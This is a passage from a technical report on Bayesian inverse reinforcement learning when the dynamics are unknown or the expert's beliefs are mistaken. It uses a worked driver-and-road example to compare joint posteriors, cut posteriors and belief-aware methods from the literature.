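| 4 | 0.868 | 0.959 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 0.621 | 0.854 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.595 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.268 | 0.925 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.084 | 0.976 |

An observer who dropped the transition term would get 0.782 for θ = 1 in every row.

The last column is a weighted average of two numbers from earlier in the report. Given the choices, the posterior probability of θ = 1 is 0.721 if φ is 0.8 and 0.9998 if φ is 0.5. The arrivals only change the weights. Each late arrival multiplies the odds that φ is 0.5 by 2.5, and each punctual one multiplies them by 0.625. Late arrivals are therefore evidence that the driver doesn't mind being late, because they suggest that the road is risky, and someone who keeps taking a risky road probably doesn't mind being late.

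The second and third columns differ because of the driver's choices. When three trips were on time, frequent use of the short road raises the probability of φ = 0.8 from 0.621 to 0.854.

A driver's choices can provide information about a road the driver never took. If the driver had taken the long road five times, the probability of φ = 0.5 would rise from 0.5 to 0.962.

Averaging over φ also makes the result less sensitive to a few arrivals. With a uniform prior on φ between 0 and 1, the posterior probability that θ = 1 is 0.594 after four punctual arrivals, 0.748 after three and 0.882 after two. The plug-in estimates for the same records were 0.500, 0.859 and 0.9998.

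### Sampling rewards and dynamics

The observer cannot write out such a table for thousands of unknown probabilities, and so needs a sampler, which moves between candidates and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. In the example, a sampler at θ = 1, φ = 0.8 might propose a move to θ = 4, φ = 0.8. It would accept the move with probability 0.00320 / 0.00827 = 0.387 and otherwise stay where it was.

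Algorithm 3 of Bajgar and colleagues extends ValueWalk, their sampler over Q-values, to unknown dynamics. For each proposal, it goes through these steps:

1. Take a candidate table of Q-values and a candidate table of transition probabilities T.
2. Turn the Q-values into a policy π with a Boltzmann formula, which serves as a smooth stand-in for always choosing the best action.
3. Build a matrix M with the entries M(s,a;s',a') = T(s'|s,a) · π(a'|s'), the probability of going from one state-action pair to the next.
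4. Recover the rewards with the backwards Bellman equation given earlier, which in matrix form is R = (I − γM) · Q, where I is the identity matrix.
5. Multiply the prior density of these rewards by the determinant of I − γM.
6. Compute the full likelihood of the record.
7. Multiply the results of the last two steps by the prior for T, and use the product to accept or reject the Q-values, the transition probabilities and the rewards together.

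The determinant is needed because the prior is a density over rewards, while the sampler moves through Q-values. It measures how much a small region of Q-values stretches or shrinks when step 4 turns it into rewards. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples, but their dynamics were known. When the sampler also draws the dynamics, leaving out the determinant changes the prior on the dynamics.

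In a problem with one state, which repeats with probability p and otherwise ends the episode, R = (1 − γp) · Q. The determinant is 1 − γp, which for γ = 0.9 falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.1 at p = 1. If p is known, the determinant is constant and cancels. If the sampler also draws p but omits the determinant, it in effect multiplies the prior on p by 1/(1 − γp). This raises the prior odds of a state that always repeats over one that never does by a factor of ten, without any evidence.

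The determinant in step 5 is exact if the policy always picks the best action. With the smooth policy of step 2, a change in Q also changes π, and the formula omits this effect. The error is small when the policy almost always picks the best action and no two actions are nearly tied.

The extra unknowns add a lot of computation. With known dynamics, the sampler can reuse the determinant until the best policy changes, but with sampled dynamics it must compute a new one for each candidate. A grid of 144 squares with four actions has 576 Q-values and, if any square could follow any other, 82,368 free transition probabilities. In practice the observer has to rule out most of these transitions in advance, for example by allowing moves only to neighbouring squares.

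### Maximising the joint likelihood

Searching for the single best pair of reward and dynamics takes less computation. Herman and colleagues do this by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes all parameters a little in the direction that raises the full likelihood fastest. Each round of their algorithm solves for the soft Q-values under the current reward and dynamics, derives the policy from them, computes how each Q-value would respond to a small change in each parameter, and then adjusts the parameters. Computing these responses requires solving a Bellman-like equation, because a change in the dynamics also affects the value of every later state. Herman and colleagues prove that solving this equation by repeated substitution converges.

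For the driver, the slope of the log-likelihood in φ is

β · (1+θ) · [4 − 5 · P(short)] + 3/φ − 1/(1−φ)

The first part comes from the choices and the rest from the arrivals. At φ = 0.75, the share of punctual arrivals, the arrivals part is zero. The choices part is 1.38 for θ = 1 and 21.1 for θ = 4. Both values are positive because either kind of driver would take such a road less often than four times in five. The algorithm therefore raises φ to the maxima given in the last section, 0.785 for θ = 1 and 0.883 for θ = 4.

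If θ can take any value, however, the best estimates are φ = 0.75 again and θ = 0.23. This θ makes P(short) exactly 0.8, so the choices do not shift the estimate of φ, and the joint method gives the same estimates as the two-step one. Joint estimation can improve the best estimate of the dynamics only when the reward is not flexible enough to fit the choices by itself. The reward can be restricted by a prior on θ, or by having few parameters with which to explain behaviour in many states.

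Herman and colleagues ran an experiment of the second kind. They laid a grid over a satellite image and simulated an expert travelling to a goal across open ground and forest. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8, and otherwise the expert slipped to one side. In the forest, a move succeeded with probability 0.3. The reward had two parameters, one for the brightness of the image (which favoured roads) and one for the goal, while the dynamics had 45. The expert knew the true dynamics, and the algorithm used this fact.

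They compared their joint method with a model-free method and with a two-step version that estimated the dynamics from recorded transitions and then held them fixed. The joint method came closer to the true dynamics and to the expert's policy, and it predicted new demonstrations better. The difference in prediction was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations. When they applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image, the difference was significant at least with more than twelve demonstrations.

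These conditions suited the joint method. The simulated expert chose actions by the same formula that the algorithm assumed, and all forest squares had the same dynamics, so what the algorithm learned in one applied to the others. The experiment shows that the expert's choices contain usable information about the dynamics when the action model is right, but it did not test the method with a wrong action model.

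### Constraints from near-optimal behaviour

The observer learns most about the dynamics from the choices when the reward is already known. As Herman and colleagues note, Golub, Chase and Yu showed in 2013 that knowing the reward leads to more accurate estimates of the dynamics. Benac, Sharma and colleagues consider this case in medicine in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024). They argue that doctors can often say which outcomes are good but not how a patient's body will respond to a treatment.

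Their method replaces the Boltzmann formula with two constraints. In each recorded state, every action the expert took must have a value at least ε higher than every action the expert did not take, and the values of the actions taken must be within ε of each other, where the observer chooses ε. Dynamics that violate either constraint have probability zero. The counts of recorded transitions determine the probabilities of the remaining dynamics in the usual way.

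For a driver with a known θ of 1 and ε = 0.4, the values of the two roads differ by 2φ − 1. If the driver had taken the short road on all five trips, the first constraint would require φ to be at least 0.7. Because the record includes one long trip, the second constraint applies instead. It restricts φ to between 0.3 and 0.7, which excludes the true value of 0.8. Including that value would require an ε of at least 0.6. Hard constraints are easy to interpret, but a single unusual trip can exclude the true value, and an action that the expert happened not to take is treated as bad.

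The method has two versions. ITL produces a point estimate by choosing, from the dynamics that satisfy the constraints, those closest to the estimate from counts. BITL, the Bayesian version, produces a posterior. It starts from the ITL estimate and moves through the permitted region, bouncing off the boundary when a step would break a constraint. This lowers the rejection rate to between 20 and 60 per cent, whereas drawing dynamics at random and discarding those that break a constraint would reject nearly every draw. Benac and colleagues believe that they are the first to infer a distribution over dynamics from expert demonstrations, although Algorithm 3 of Bajgar and colleagues, from the same year, also yields one.

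On a grid of 25 squares, planning with BITL's posterior led to a near-optimal action in 78 per cent of states. The figure was 65 per cent for both ITL and the method of Herman and colleagues, and 37 per cent for counting alone. On ten randomly generated problems, it was 76 per cent for ITL and 54 per cent for Herman and colleagues' method. On either task, ITL took less than a second and Herman and colleagues' method took up to two minutes. BITL took about four hours on the grid.

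The simulated experts chose only near-optimal actions, as the constraints assume, so the comparison favoured ITL and BITL, much as the satellite experiment had favoured the joint method. Better decisions also did not always come from more accurate dynamics. On the grid, the distance between estimated and true dynamics was 159 for BITL and 160 for a posterior that ignored the expert's choices. When Benac and colleagues changed the reward on the random problems, BITL chose a near-optimal action in 38 per cent of states, compared with 46 per cent for simple counting. The constraints had pushed the dynamics towards values that made the expert's behaviour near-optimal under the old reward, and those values need not help with a new one.

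An extension of ITL also estimates the reward. In a test on 20 data sets from the grid, 73 per cent of its actions were near-optimal, the same as for the version given the reward. But its initial guess already had the correct location and reward of 10 for the goal, so only the penalties elsewhere were unknown.

Benac and colleagues also applied the methods to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. In one state where doctors had never given intravenous treatment, Herman and colleagues' method predicted a single outcome with certainty, while ITL assigned probability to several. The driver's record can produce the same false certainty. After five long trips and no short ones, every candidate θ fits best with φ = 0, so a method that returns only the best fit would estimate that the short road is never on time. The joint posterior with two candidate roads gives the bad road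 a probability of 0.962, so it does not rule out the other road.

### When the action model is wrong

The choices provide evidence about the road only if the observer understands why the driver makes them. Suppose a driver with θ = 4 takes the short road every morning because it passes a child's school, a reason missing from the record. Of 20 trips, ten are on time and ten are late, since the true φ is 0.5.

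The road failed on half of the observed trips, so the arrivals alone give φ = 0.8 a probability of 0.011. The joint posterior, which also uses the driver's choices, gives it 0.984. If φ = 0.5, even a driver with θ = 1 would have no preference for the short road and would take it 20 times in a row in about one record in a million. With φ = 0.8, the same driver would do so in about one record in 194. The choices therefore favour φ = 0.8 by more than 5,000 to 1, which outweighs the 87 to 1 against it from the arrivals.

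More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because in each further pair of trips, one late and one punctual, the misleading evidence from the choices would outweigh the accurate evidence from the arrivals.

The same problem arises in statistical models that combine several sources of data. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, call the parts of such a model modules and warn that a fault in one can distort the estimates in the others. In pharmacology, for example, researchers usually trust their model of how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug more than their model of the drug's effects. Some therefore fit the first model separately, so that errors in the second cannot affect it.

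### Cut posteriors

A cut posterior applies this remedy without going back to a plug-in estimate. Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, sets it out for two parameters that he also happens to call θ and φ. In the terms of the road example, the two posteriors are

joint: P(θ|choices,φ) · P(φ|choices,arrivals)

cut: P(θ|choices,φ) · P(φ|arrivals)

The joint and cut posteriors have the same first factor. Their second factors differ because the cut posterior leaves out the evidence about the road from the choices, which statisticians call feedback. This evidence is the policy term averaged over θ. For the original five trips, it is 0.0560 at φ = 0.8 and 0.0156 at φ = 0.5, and the ratio of these values multiplies the odds of the good road by 3.6 in the joint posterior.

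Unlike a plug-in estimate, the cut posterior retains the uncertainty about φ that remains after observing the arrivals. When three of the four arrivals are punctual, the cut posterior probability of θ = 1 is 0.621 · 0.721 + 0.379 · 0.9998 = 0.827, compared with 0.762 under the joint posterior.

In the school example, the cut posterior correctly keeps the probability of φ = 0.8 at 0.011, but it still gives θ = 1 a probability above 0.999, when the true θ is 4. Cutting the feedback keeps a wrong model of the driver from distorting the estimate of the road, but it cannot correct the estimate of the driver, which depends on that model.

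Plummer uses data on cervical cancer from 13 populations to show how much difference a cut can make. Surveys measured the prevalence of infection with high-risk types of human papillomavirus in each population, and cancer registries gave the number of cases. In the full model, the cancer data also influenced the estimates of prevalence, through an assumed relationship between the two that he considered speculative. The full and cut posteriors for the strength of that relationship hardly overlapped.

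He also found that a popular method for computing the cut posterior was unreliable. It alternates between drawing a new φ without using the choices and taking one sampling step for θ. That single step is often too short for θ to adjust to the new φ. In the cancer example, three versions of the sampler in the same software package converged to three different answers.

His more reliable alternative is also easy to apply to demonstrations:

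1. Draw many values of φ from the posterior based on the outcomes alone.
2. For each value, run an ordinary Bayesian IRL method as if that φ were known.
3. Pool the resulting samples of θ.

The second step can use any method for known dynamics, and its runs can be done in parallel. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of runs. Plummer used 1,000 runs for the cancer data because the results varied far more between draws of φ than within a single run.

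### Choosing between the joint and the cut posterior

If the whole model is right, the joint posterior is the better choice because it uses all the evidence. The observer rarely knows whether the model is right, but can partly check it against the arrivals. Jacob and colleagues propose comparing the alternatives by how well they predict the data. The observer first finds the distribution for φ that best predicts the arrivals, then keeps that distribution and finds the way of inferring θ that best predicts the choices.

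For the original five trips, an observer who starts with equal probabilities for the two roads gives the recorded arrivals a probability of 0.0825. An observer who first updates on the choices gives the arrivals a probability of 0.0937. The choices slightly improve the prediction, so there is no reason to use the cut posterior. In the school example, updating on the choices makes the recorded arrivals about 43 times less probable, which is a strong reason to use the cut posterior.

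A simpler check is to compute both posteriors and compare them. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) treats a conflict between them as a sign that the suspect module needs revision, and suggests replacing its likelihood to see whether the conflict disappears. Here that would mean trying another model of the driver. Some disagreement is normal, such as 0.621 versus 0.854 for the good road after the original five trips, but a jump from 0.011 to 0.984 suggests that the action model is missing something important. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes intermediate methods that reduce the influence of the suspect module without removing it.

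None of these checks works for actions without recorded outcomes, because the observer has nothing to test the choices against. The joint posterior can also help most with these actions. An observer who relies on it for them needs other evidence for the action model, such as the expert's behaviour in states where the dynamics are well known.

The joint posterior therefore makes most sense when outcomes are scarce and the action model has predicted well on other data. The cut posterior is safer when outcomes are plentiful but the expert's reasons are doubtful, especially if someone will use the estimated dynamics for another purpose, such as advising other drivers about the road. With plenty of outcomes, the cut also loses little information about φ, because the arrivals alone determine it quite precisely.

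Jacob and colleagues warn that a parameter shared by two modules may not mean the same thing in both. For the driver, the Q-values depend on the belief ψ, which may differ from φ. If it does, even a perfect estimate of φ from the arrivals is the wrong value to use in the Q-values.

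## When the expert is wrong or still learning about the dynamics

In the last two sections the driver knew how reliable the short road was. Many drivers don't, and go by a few bad mornings or a neighbour's complaint. The policy term then contains the driver's belief ψ, while the transition term contains the true φ:

P(D|θ,φ,ψ) = ρ(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ;θ,ψ) · ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ;φ)

With A(θ,ψ) for the policy term and B(φ) for the transition term, and a constant initial-state term, the posterior for the driver's reward and belief is

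P(θ,ψ|D) = A(θ,ψ) · ∫ B(φ) · P(θ,ψ,φ) dφ / P(D)

If φ is independent of the pair (θ,ψ) under the prior, the prior factors into P(θ,ψ) · P(φ). The integral is then P(θ,ψ) times a number that is the same for every driver, so the transition term cancels again. θ and ψ may still depend on each other, for example if anxious drivers mind lateness more and also expect more jams.

Suppose ψ is 0.8 or 0.5 with equal probability, regardless of the true road and θ. For four short trips and one long one, the policy terms add up to 0.0807 + 0.03125 = 0.1120 for θ = 1 and to 0.03125 + 0.0000048 = 0.0313 for θ = 4. The posterior for θ = 1 is 0.782 whether all four short trips were punctual or none was. This figure is correct here because ψ doesn't depend on the true road, but it was an error in the last section, where the driver knew the road.

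The observer can still learn about the short road, but only from the arrivals, because the driver's frequent use of it is now evidence only that the driver thinks it is reliable.

### Priors that link belief to truth

Complete independence is rarely plausible, because people who use a road learn something about it. Suppose the observer thinks that φ is 0.8 or 0.5 with equal probability and that, in either case, the driver's belief ψ is right nine times out of ten. The integral then depends on ψ. For three punctual arrivals and one late one, it contributes a factor of 0.9 · 0.1024 + 0.1 · 0.0625 = 0.0984 if ψ = 0.8, and 0.0665 if ψ = 0.5. The arrivals therefore affect the posterior for ψ, and through it the posterior for θ.

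| On time, out of four | θ = 1, belief unrelated to the road | θ = 1, belief right nine times in ten | θ = 1, driver knows the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.782 | 0.740 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.782 | 0.821 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.782 | 0.880 | 0.925 |
| 0 | 0.782 | 0.908 | 0.976 |

The last two columns differ little when most trips were punctual, and differ more as the number of late arrivals grows. After four late arrivals, the observer has to consider that the driver may have been too optimistic about a bad road, which would explain the choices without a low θ.

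### False rewards from mistaken beliefs

Most IRL methods use the last column's assumption. If the driver is in fact mistaken, the observer has to explain the resulting choices by a reward the driver doesn't have. When θ can take any value, an observer who knows φ and assumes that the driver does too will settle on the θ̂ that gives the short road the same value as the driver's own belief and reward do:

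φ − (1−φ)θ̂ = ψ − (1−ψ)θ

Solving for the error gives

θ̂ − θ = (φ − ψ) · (1 + θ) / (1 − φ)

For the pessimistic driver from the start of the report, with θ = 1, ψ = 0.5 and φ = 0.8, this gives θ̂ = 4. For an optimistic driver on the same road, with θ = 4 and ψ = 0.9, it gives θ̂ = 1.5. The error is worst on reliable roads, where the denominator is small. With φ = 0.95, a driver with θ = 1 and ψ = 0.9 appears to have θ = 3, even though ψ is only 0.05 too low.

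A longer record makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose the pessimistic driver with θ = 1 takes the short road on 10 of 20 trips. An observer who assumes that the driver knows φ = 0.8 gives θ = 4 a posterior of 0.968. An observer who allows ψ to be either 0.8 or 0.5, independently of the road, gives it a posterior of 0.492. The second observer learns almost nothing about θ because dislike of lateness and distrust of the road explain these choices equally well.

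The false reward predicts behaviour correctly as long as the driver's belief stays the same, but it fails once someone tells the driver that the road is on time four days out of five. The driver, who never minded lateness much, then takes the short road with probability 0.769, but the observer who inferred θ = 4 still expects 0.5.

### Beliefs inferred from known rewards

The observer can separate belief from reward by first watching the expert in a task whose reward is already known. If θ = 1 and β = 2 are known, the frequency p of short trips determines the belief:

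ψ = [ log(p / (1−p)) / β + θ ] / (1 + θ)

A frequency of 0.8 gives ψ = 0.847. Suppose the same driver also takes the road on half of their trips to the airport, where being late is worse. The driver then values the two roads equally, so the penalty for missing a flight is ψ / (1−ψ) = 5.5. An observer who used the true φ = 0.8 would estimate it at 4.

Reddy and colleagues use this two-stage approach for problems with many states. They assume that the expert follows the action model with soft Q-values described earlier and that the real dynamics are known. Each training task has its own Q-values because its reward is different, but all tasks share one set of believed dynamics. The algorithm searches for the Q-values and beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable, while penalising any mismatch between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. It never fits the beliefs to the recorded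 next states, because a mistaken expert expected different ones.

One training task may not be enough to identify a person's beliefs about the dynamics. If the person always heads for the same target, the belief that every move leads straight to it would explain their actions perfectly. Demonstrations with other targets rule this out. Another remedy is to restrict the beliefs the algorithm considers, for example by assuming that the person expects each action to do what some other available action really does, like a player who has confused two buttons. In principle the algorithm can also run with unknown rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

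They first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid, with each of the 49 squares as a possible target. The simulated users mixed up the four direction buttons but otherwise acted near-optimally. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. A standard causal entropy method failed to infer the rewards when it assumed that the users' beliefs matched the real dynamics, but recovered accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. However, the two-stage method had the advantage of training tasks with known rewards.

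In a user study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player attempted nine landing sites, five times each with help from the computer and five times each without. The algorithm chose among 100 versions of the game's physics and found that the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The computer then estimated where a player expected each command to take the craft and executed the command that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

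The inferred beliefs were evidently useful, but the players may not have held them. Someone who knows exactly how fast the craft falls but reacts too late would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people who know the real dynamics plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to compute. The distinction hardly matters for helping a player, but a claim about what the player believes would need other evidence, such as the player's own predictions of where the craft will go.

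### Tennis serves

Economists have applied the same idea to professional tennis players. In Rawat and Rust's example, the server earns a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The state is the score, the action is the direction of the serve, and the believed dynamics give the server's perceived chance of winning the point with each serve. If the observer knows this reward and has a formula with few parameters for the beliefs, they can infer the beliefs from the serves without assuming rational expectations.

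Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied choices between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. In game theory, a server who mixes directions in equilibrium must win equally often with each, because otherwise the server could win more often by favoring the better direction. Anderson and colleagues rejected a version of this prediction, that every serve strategy gives the same probability of winning the service game. They also computed the best strategy against each receiver's play and found that it would significantly raise most elite servers' chance of winning.

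By contrast, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, analysed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to the equilibrium prediction, and women's somewhat less so. The two studies tested different implications of the theory, so both results could hold for the same players. For example, a server might win points equally often in every direction on average and still choose badly at particular scores.

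Even when servers do miss chances to win, a mistaken belief is only one explanation. They may also care about something besides the result, such as hitting aces or saving energy for the next set. If we fix the reward at 1 for a win, we will mistake these preferences for false beliefs about the serve. The opposite error occurs with the pessimistic driver, whose false belief about the road is mistaken for a preference. Tennis is a good setting because the reward is unusually clear, but the inferred beliefs depend on the assumed reward as much as an inferred reward depends on assumed beliefs.

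### A prior on the expert's accuracy

When no task has a known reward, the observer needs a prior on the belief. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a likelihood with an unknown reward and an unknown belief, and omit the transition term because the true dynamics depend on neither. They then bring the recorded transitions back through the prior:

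P(θ,ψ) ∝ exp( λ · Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ;ψ) )

The parameter λ sets how accurate the observer expects the expert's belief to be. For the driver, the prior is B(ψ) raised to the power λ. This is not strictly a prior, because it uses the record.

With λ = 0, the driver's belief is unrelated to the recorded arrivals, and the posterior for θ = 1 is 0.782. With λ = 1, the product A(θ,ψ) · B(ψ) is the same as for a driver who knows the road, and the posterior is 0.762. As λ grows further, the arrivals outweigh the choices and the belief concentrates on the candidate that best predicts the arrivals, here 0.8, so the posterior approaches 0.721. If ψ could take any value, the belief would instead approach the 0.75 found by counting, and the posterior for θ = 1 would approach the plug-in figure of 0.859.

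Values of λ above 1 are therefore hard to justify as statements about the expert's knowledge, because λ = 1 already describes an expert whose belief is exactly right. A larger λ counts each arrival more than once. This does little harm when there are thousands of recorded transitions, but with only four recorded arrivals it means assuming that the driver's settled opinion matches what happened by chance that week.

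Wei and colleagues have a different reason for a large λ: it leads to cautious policies. They rewrite the expected log of the policy term, with later steps discounted, as the sum of two parts (in units where β = 1):

1. the reward the expert earns in the real environment, minus the value that the best policy would have from the start in the believed dynamics;
2. γ times the difference between the believed and true expected values of the next state, averaged over the states and actions the expert visited.

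A large λ makes the believed dynamics accurate where there are data, so the second part is close to zero. The algorithm can then raise the first part by lowering the value of the best policy under the believed dynamics. Recorded transitions determine the dynamics where there are data, so the algorithm makes predicted outcomes worse everywhere else. A policy planned with these dynamics therefore avoids situations that nobody has demonstrated.

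For the driver who took the long road five times, the best fit is again a short road that is never on time. A learner who plans with that estimate will avoid the short road, which is prudent if the learner has no other information about it, but the estimate is a poor measure of what the driver believes.

They also bound how much worse than the expert the learned policy can be:

|J(π̂) − J(π)| ≤ ε_π / (1−γ) + γ · (C+1) · Rmax · √(2ε_T) / (1−γ)²

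J is the expected discounted score in the real environment. ε_π measures how poorly the learned policy predicts the expert's actions, and ε_T measures how poorly the estimated dynamics predict the next states on the expert's path. C limits how much more often the learner visits any state-action pair than the expert does, and Rmax limits the size of the rewards, with an allowance for entropy. With γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies ε_π by 10 and the square root in the ε_T term by 90 · (C+1) · Rmax, so accurate dynamics matter a great deal. The bound never reaches zero for an expert who acts partly at random, because ε_π is the average negative log-probability of the expert's actions, and even a perfect model cannot predict those with certainty.

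Wei and colleagues compared λ = 0.001, 0.5 and 10 with a two-step method on a 5 × 5 grid, where the expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. All four gave the goal the highest reward. The two larger values of λ gave high rewards only to squares near the goal, while λ = 0.001 and the two-step method also gave them to squares much further away. With λ = 0.001, the believed dynamics included many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. Because this value put too little weight on matching the recorded transitions, the algorithm explained the expert's actions partly by attributing to the expert overly optimistic beliefs about where they led.

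The paper likens the λ = 0.001 version to Herman and colleagues' method. This comparison seems unfair because that method maximises the full likelihood, including the transitions, and so corresponds more closely to λ = 1.

The larger tests used three simulated robots and three sets of recorded transitions for each, with ten expert trajectories. Wei and colleagues' two algorithms outperformed the earlier methods in six of the nine combinations and came very close to the best in two more. They did clearly worse in the last, where the transitions covered little of the expert's behaviour and assuming the worst may have been too cautious. When updating the dynamics, the algorithms weighted the recorded transitions 100 times as heavily as the expert's choices. The results support the claim about robust policies, but the experiments did not test whether the method can recover a mistaken belief.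 Wei and colleagues leave biased human experts to future work.

### Ignorance and temptation

Mistaken beliefs and inconsistency over time are two of the systematic reasons why people fail to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer an agent's beliefs and time inconsistency together with its preferences. Their agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. An agent may wrongly believe that a restaurant is open, which is in effect a mistake about the dynamics, because it expects walking to the door to lead to a meal. An agent may also weight a reward d steps away by 1/(1+kd), where k sets how steeply rewards lose value with delay. Under this rule, an agent can prefer a healthy lunch when both options are far away but prefer a doughnut when standing outside the doughnut shop.

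The observer puts a prior on the restaurants' utilities and on the agent's initial belief, discount rate k, choice noise and type. The type specifies whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it foresees its own lapses. A "naive" agent plans as if its preferences will not change, while a "sophisticated" one takes a longer route to avoid temptation. The Boltzmann formula, applied to expected utilities under the agent's belief, gives the likelihood of the route for each combination of these values.

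In one scenario, the agent takes a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. It may have been avoiding the doughnut shop on the direct route, or it may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. As with the driver, the preferences that the route supports depend on what the agent believed. If the observer is confident that the agent thought the noodle shop was open, the route is evidence that it likes noodles, but if the agent knew the shop was closed, the route contains no information about noodles.

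The model can infer a preference for the option the agent chose less often. After two visits to the doughnut chain and one to the café, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the pattern of routes suggested that the agent had given in to temptation. A model that did not allow for inconsistent agents inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

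Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. Of 50 participants who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this does not establish a clear majority. In another experiment, 71 people wrote explanations of a single walk. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the model and the participants, with false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. The agents were fictional and had no true preferences to recover, so the experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not whether people are right about each other. Evans and colleagues call for other standards of evaluation.

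### Experts who learn during the record

A mistaken driver may also learn from each trip on the short road and notice the mistake, so the belief behind the fifth choice can differ from the belief behind the first. Ramachandran and Amir's assumption of a stationary policy then fails, and a policy term with a single ψ is wrong.

The remedy is to make the belief part of the state. Let bₜ be the belief before step t and let a rule f say how the expert updates it:

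bₜ₊₁ = f(bₜ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

P(D|θ,φ,b₀) = ρ(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ,bₜ;θ) · ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ;φ)

Suppose the driver starts as if they had already seen four punctual short trips and one late one, so they believe a short trip will be punctual with probability 0.8. They update this belief after every short trip and consider only today's trip when choosing. The driver takes the short road, then the long road, then the short road three more times, and one of the short trips is late. The table shows the driver's belief before each choice when the late trip is the first and when it is the last.

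| Trip | Choice | ψ if the first trip is late | ψ if the last trip is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | long | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 3 | short | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 4 | short | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| 5 | short | 0.750 | 0.875 |

If the first trip is late, the policy term is 0.0884 for θ = 1 and 0.0093 for θ = 4, and the posterior for θ = 1 is 0.905. If the last trip is late, the terms are 0.0837 and 0.0528, and the posterior is 0.613. A stationary policy term with ψ = 0.8 gives a posterior of 0.721 in both cases. A driver who takes the road three more times after a late first trip probably doesn't mind being late. A late arrival on the last trip comes after all the choices, so it cannot have influenced them.

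The transition term still cancels if φ is independent of θ and the driver's initial belief, because the policy term does not contain φ. But when the driver is learning, the observer still needs the recorded arrivals, because they determine the beliefs in the policy term. The observer could drop the arrivals along with the transition term when the driver's belief was fixed and every arrival ended the trip.

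The rule f has to be known or inferred, and it is often uncertain. Some drivers weight last week more heavily than last year. Others hear about jams on the radio, so their beliefs change for reasons missing from the record. The likelihood then needs a probability for the belief at each step. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) has a likelihood of this form, with separate factors for the action given the previous belief, the next state given the action, and the new belief given the new state. The paper then assumes that the agent sees its environment perfectly, which removes the belief factor. For a learning driver, the new belief would also have to depend on the old one, because a single trip does not erase earlier experience. Evans and colleagues' agents update this way, by applying Bayes' rule to what they observe as they walk.

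A stationary policy term is a good approximation if the expert has a lot of experience. After 500 trips, 400 of them punctual, one more late arrival lowers ψ only from 0.8 to 0.798. The approximation may also work for beginners who learn slowly. Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander study assumed stationary beliefs although its players had only 9 to 18 practice rounds. On average, the players rated "I improved over time" 3.08 out of 7 for their unassisted play, which suggests that their beliefs had not changed much.

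Another option is to use only the later part of the record, when the belief has settled. But it may have settled on the wrong value, because trips on the long road provide no information about the short one. A driver with θ = 4 who starts out believing that ψ = 0.5 takes the short road only about once in 21 trips, so a mistaken belief can last for months even if the driver learns properly from experience.

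An expert who looks further ahead may also choose an action for what it reveals. Rawat and Rust note that the state must then include the person's current beliefs. Their classic example is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best. Suppose a driver with θ = 4 and the same initial experience has two trips left and doesn't discount the second. The short road is worth 0 today, the same as the long one. But with probability 0.8 it will be punctual, which raises ψ to 0.833 and makes the short road worth 0.167 tomorrow. After a late arrival, the driver can take the long road tomorrow. The information is therefore worth 0.8 · 0.167 = 0.133, and the driver takes the short road today with probability 0.566 instead of 0.5. An observer who ignored this motive would attribute the difference to a greater tolerance of lateness and estimate θ at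 3.3 instead of 4.

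## When the reward parameter also affects the dynamics

So far, φ has described only the road. Drivers differed in how much they minded being late, but they all faced the same chance of a jam, so the transition term could cancel. However, drivers also affect how their trips turn out. Someone who hates being late may drive faster, in which case the same trait determines both the penalty for lateness and the chance of avoiding it. Bodily costs can work in a similar way, since a painful knee makes walking unpleasant and a stumble more likely.

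Write φ = g(θ) for the link between the trait and the outcome, and assume that the driver knows it. The likelihood becomes

P(D|θ) = ρ(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ;θ,g(θ)) · ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ;g(θ))

The policy term depends on θ through both what the driver wants and what the driver expects to happen. The transition term also depends on θ, so it no longer cancels in comparisons between candidate values of θ, even if the observer knows g exactly.

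### Arrivals as evidence about the driver

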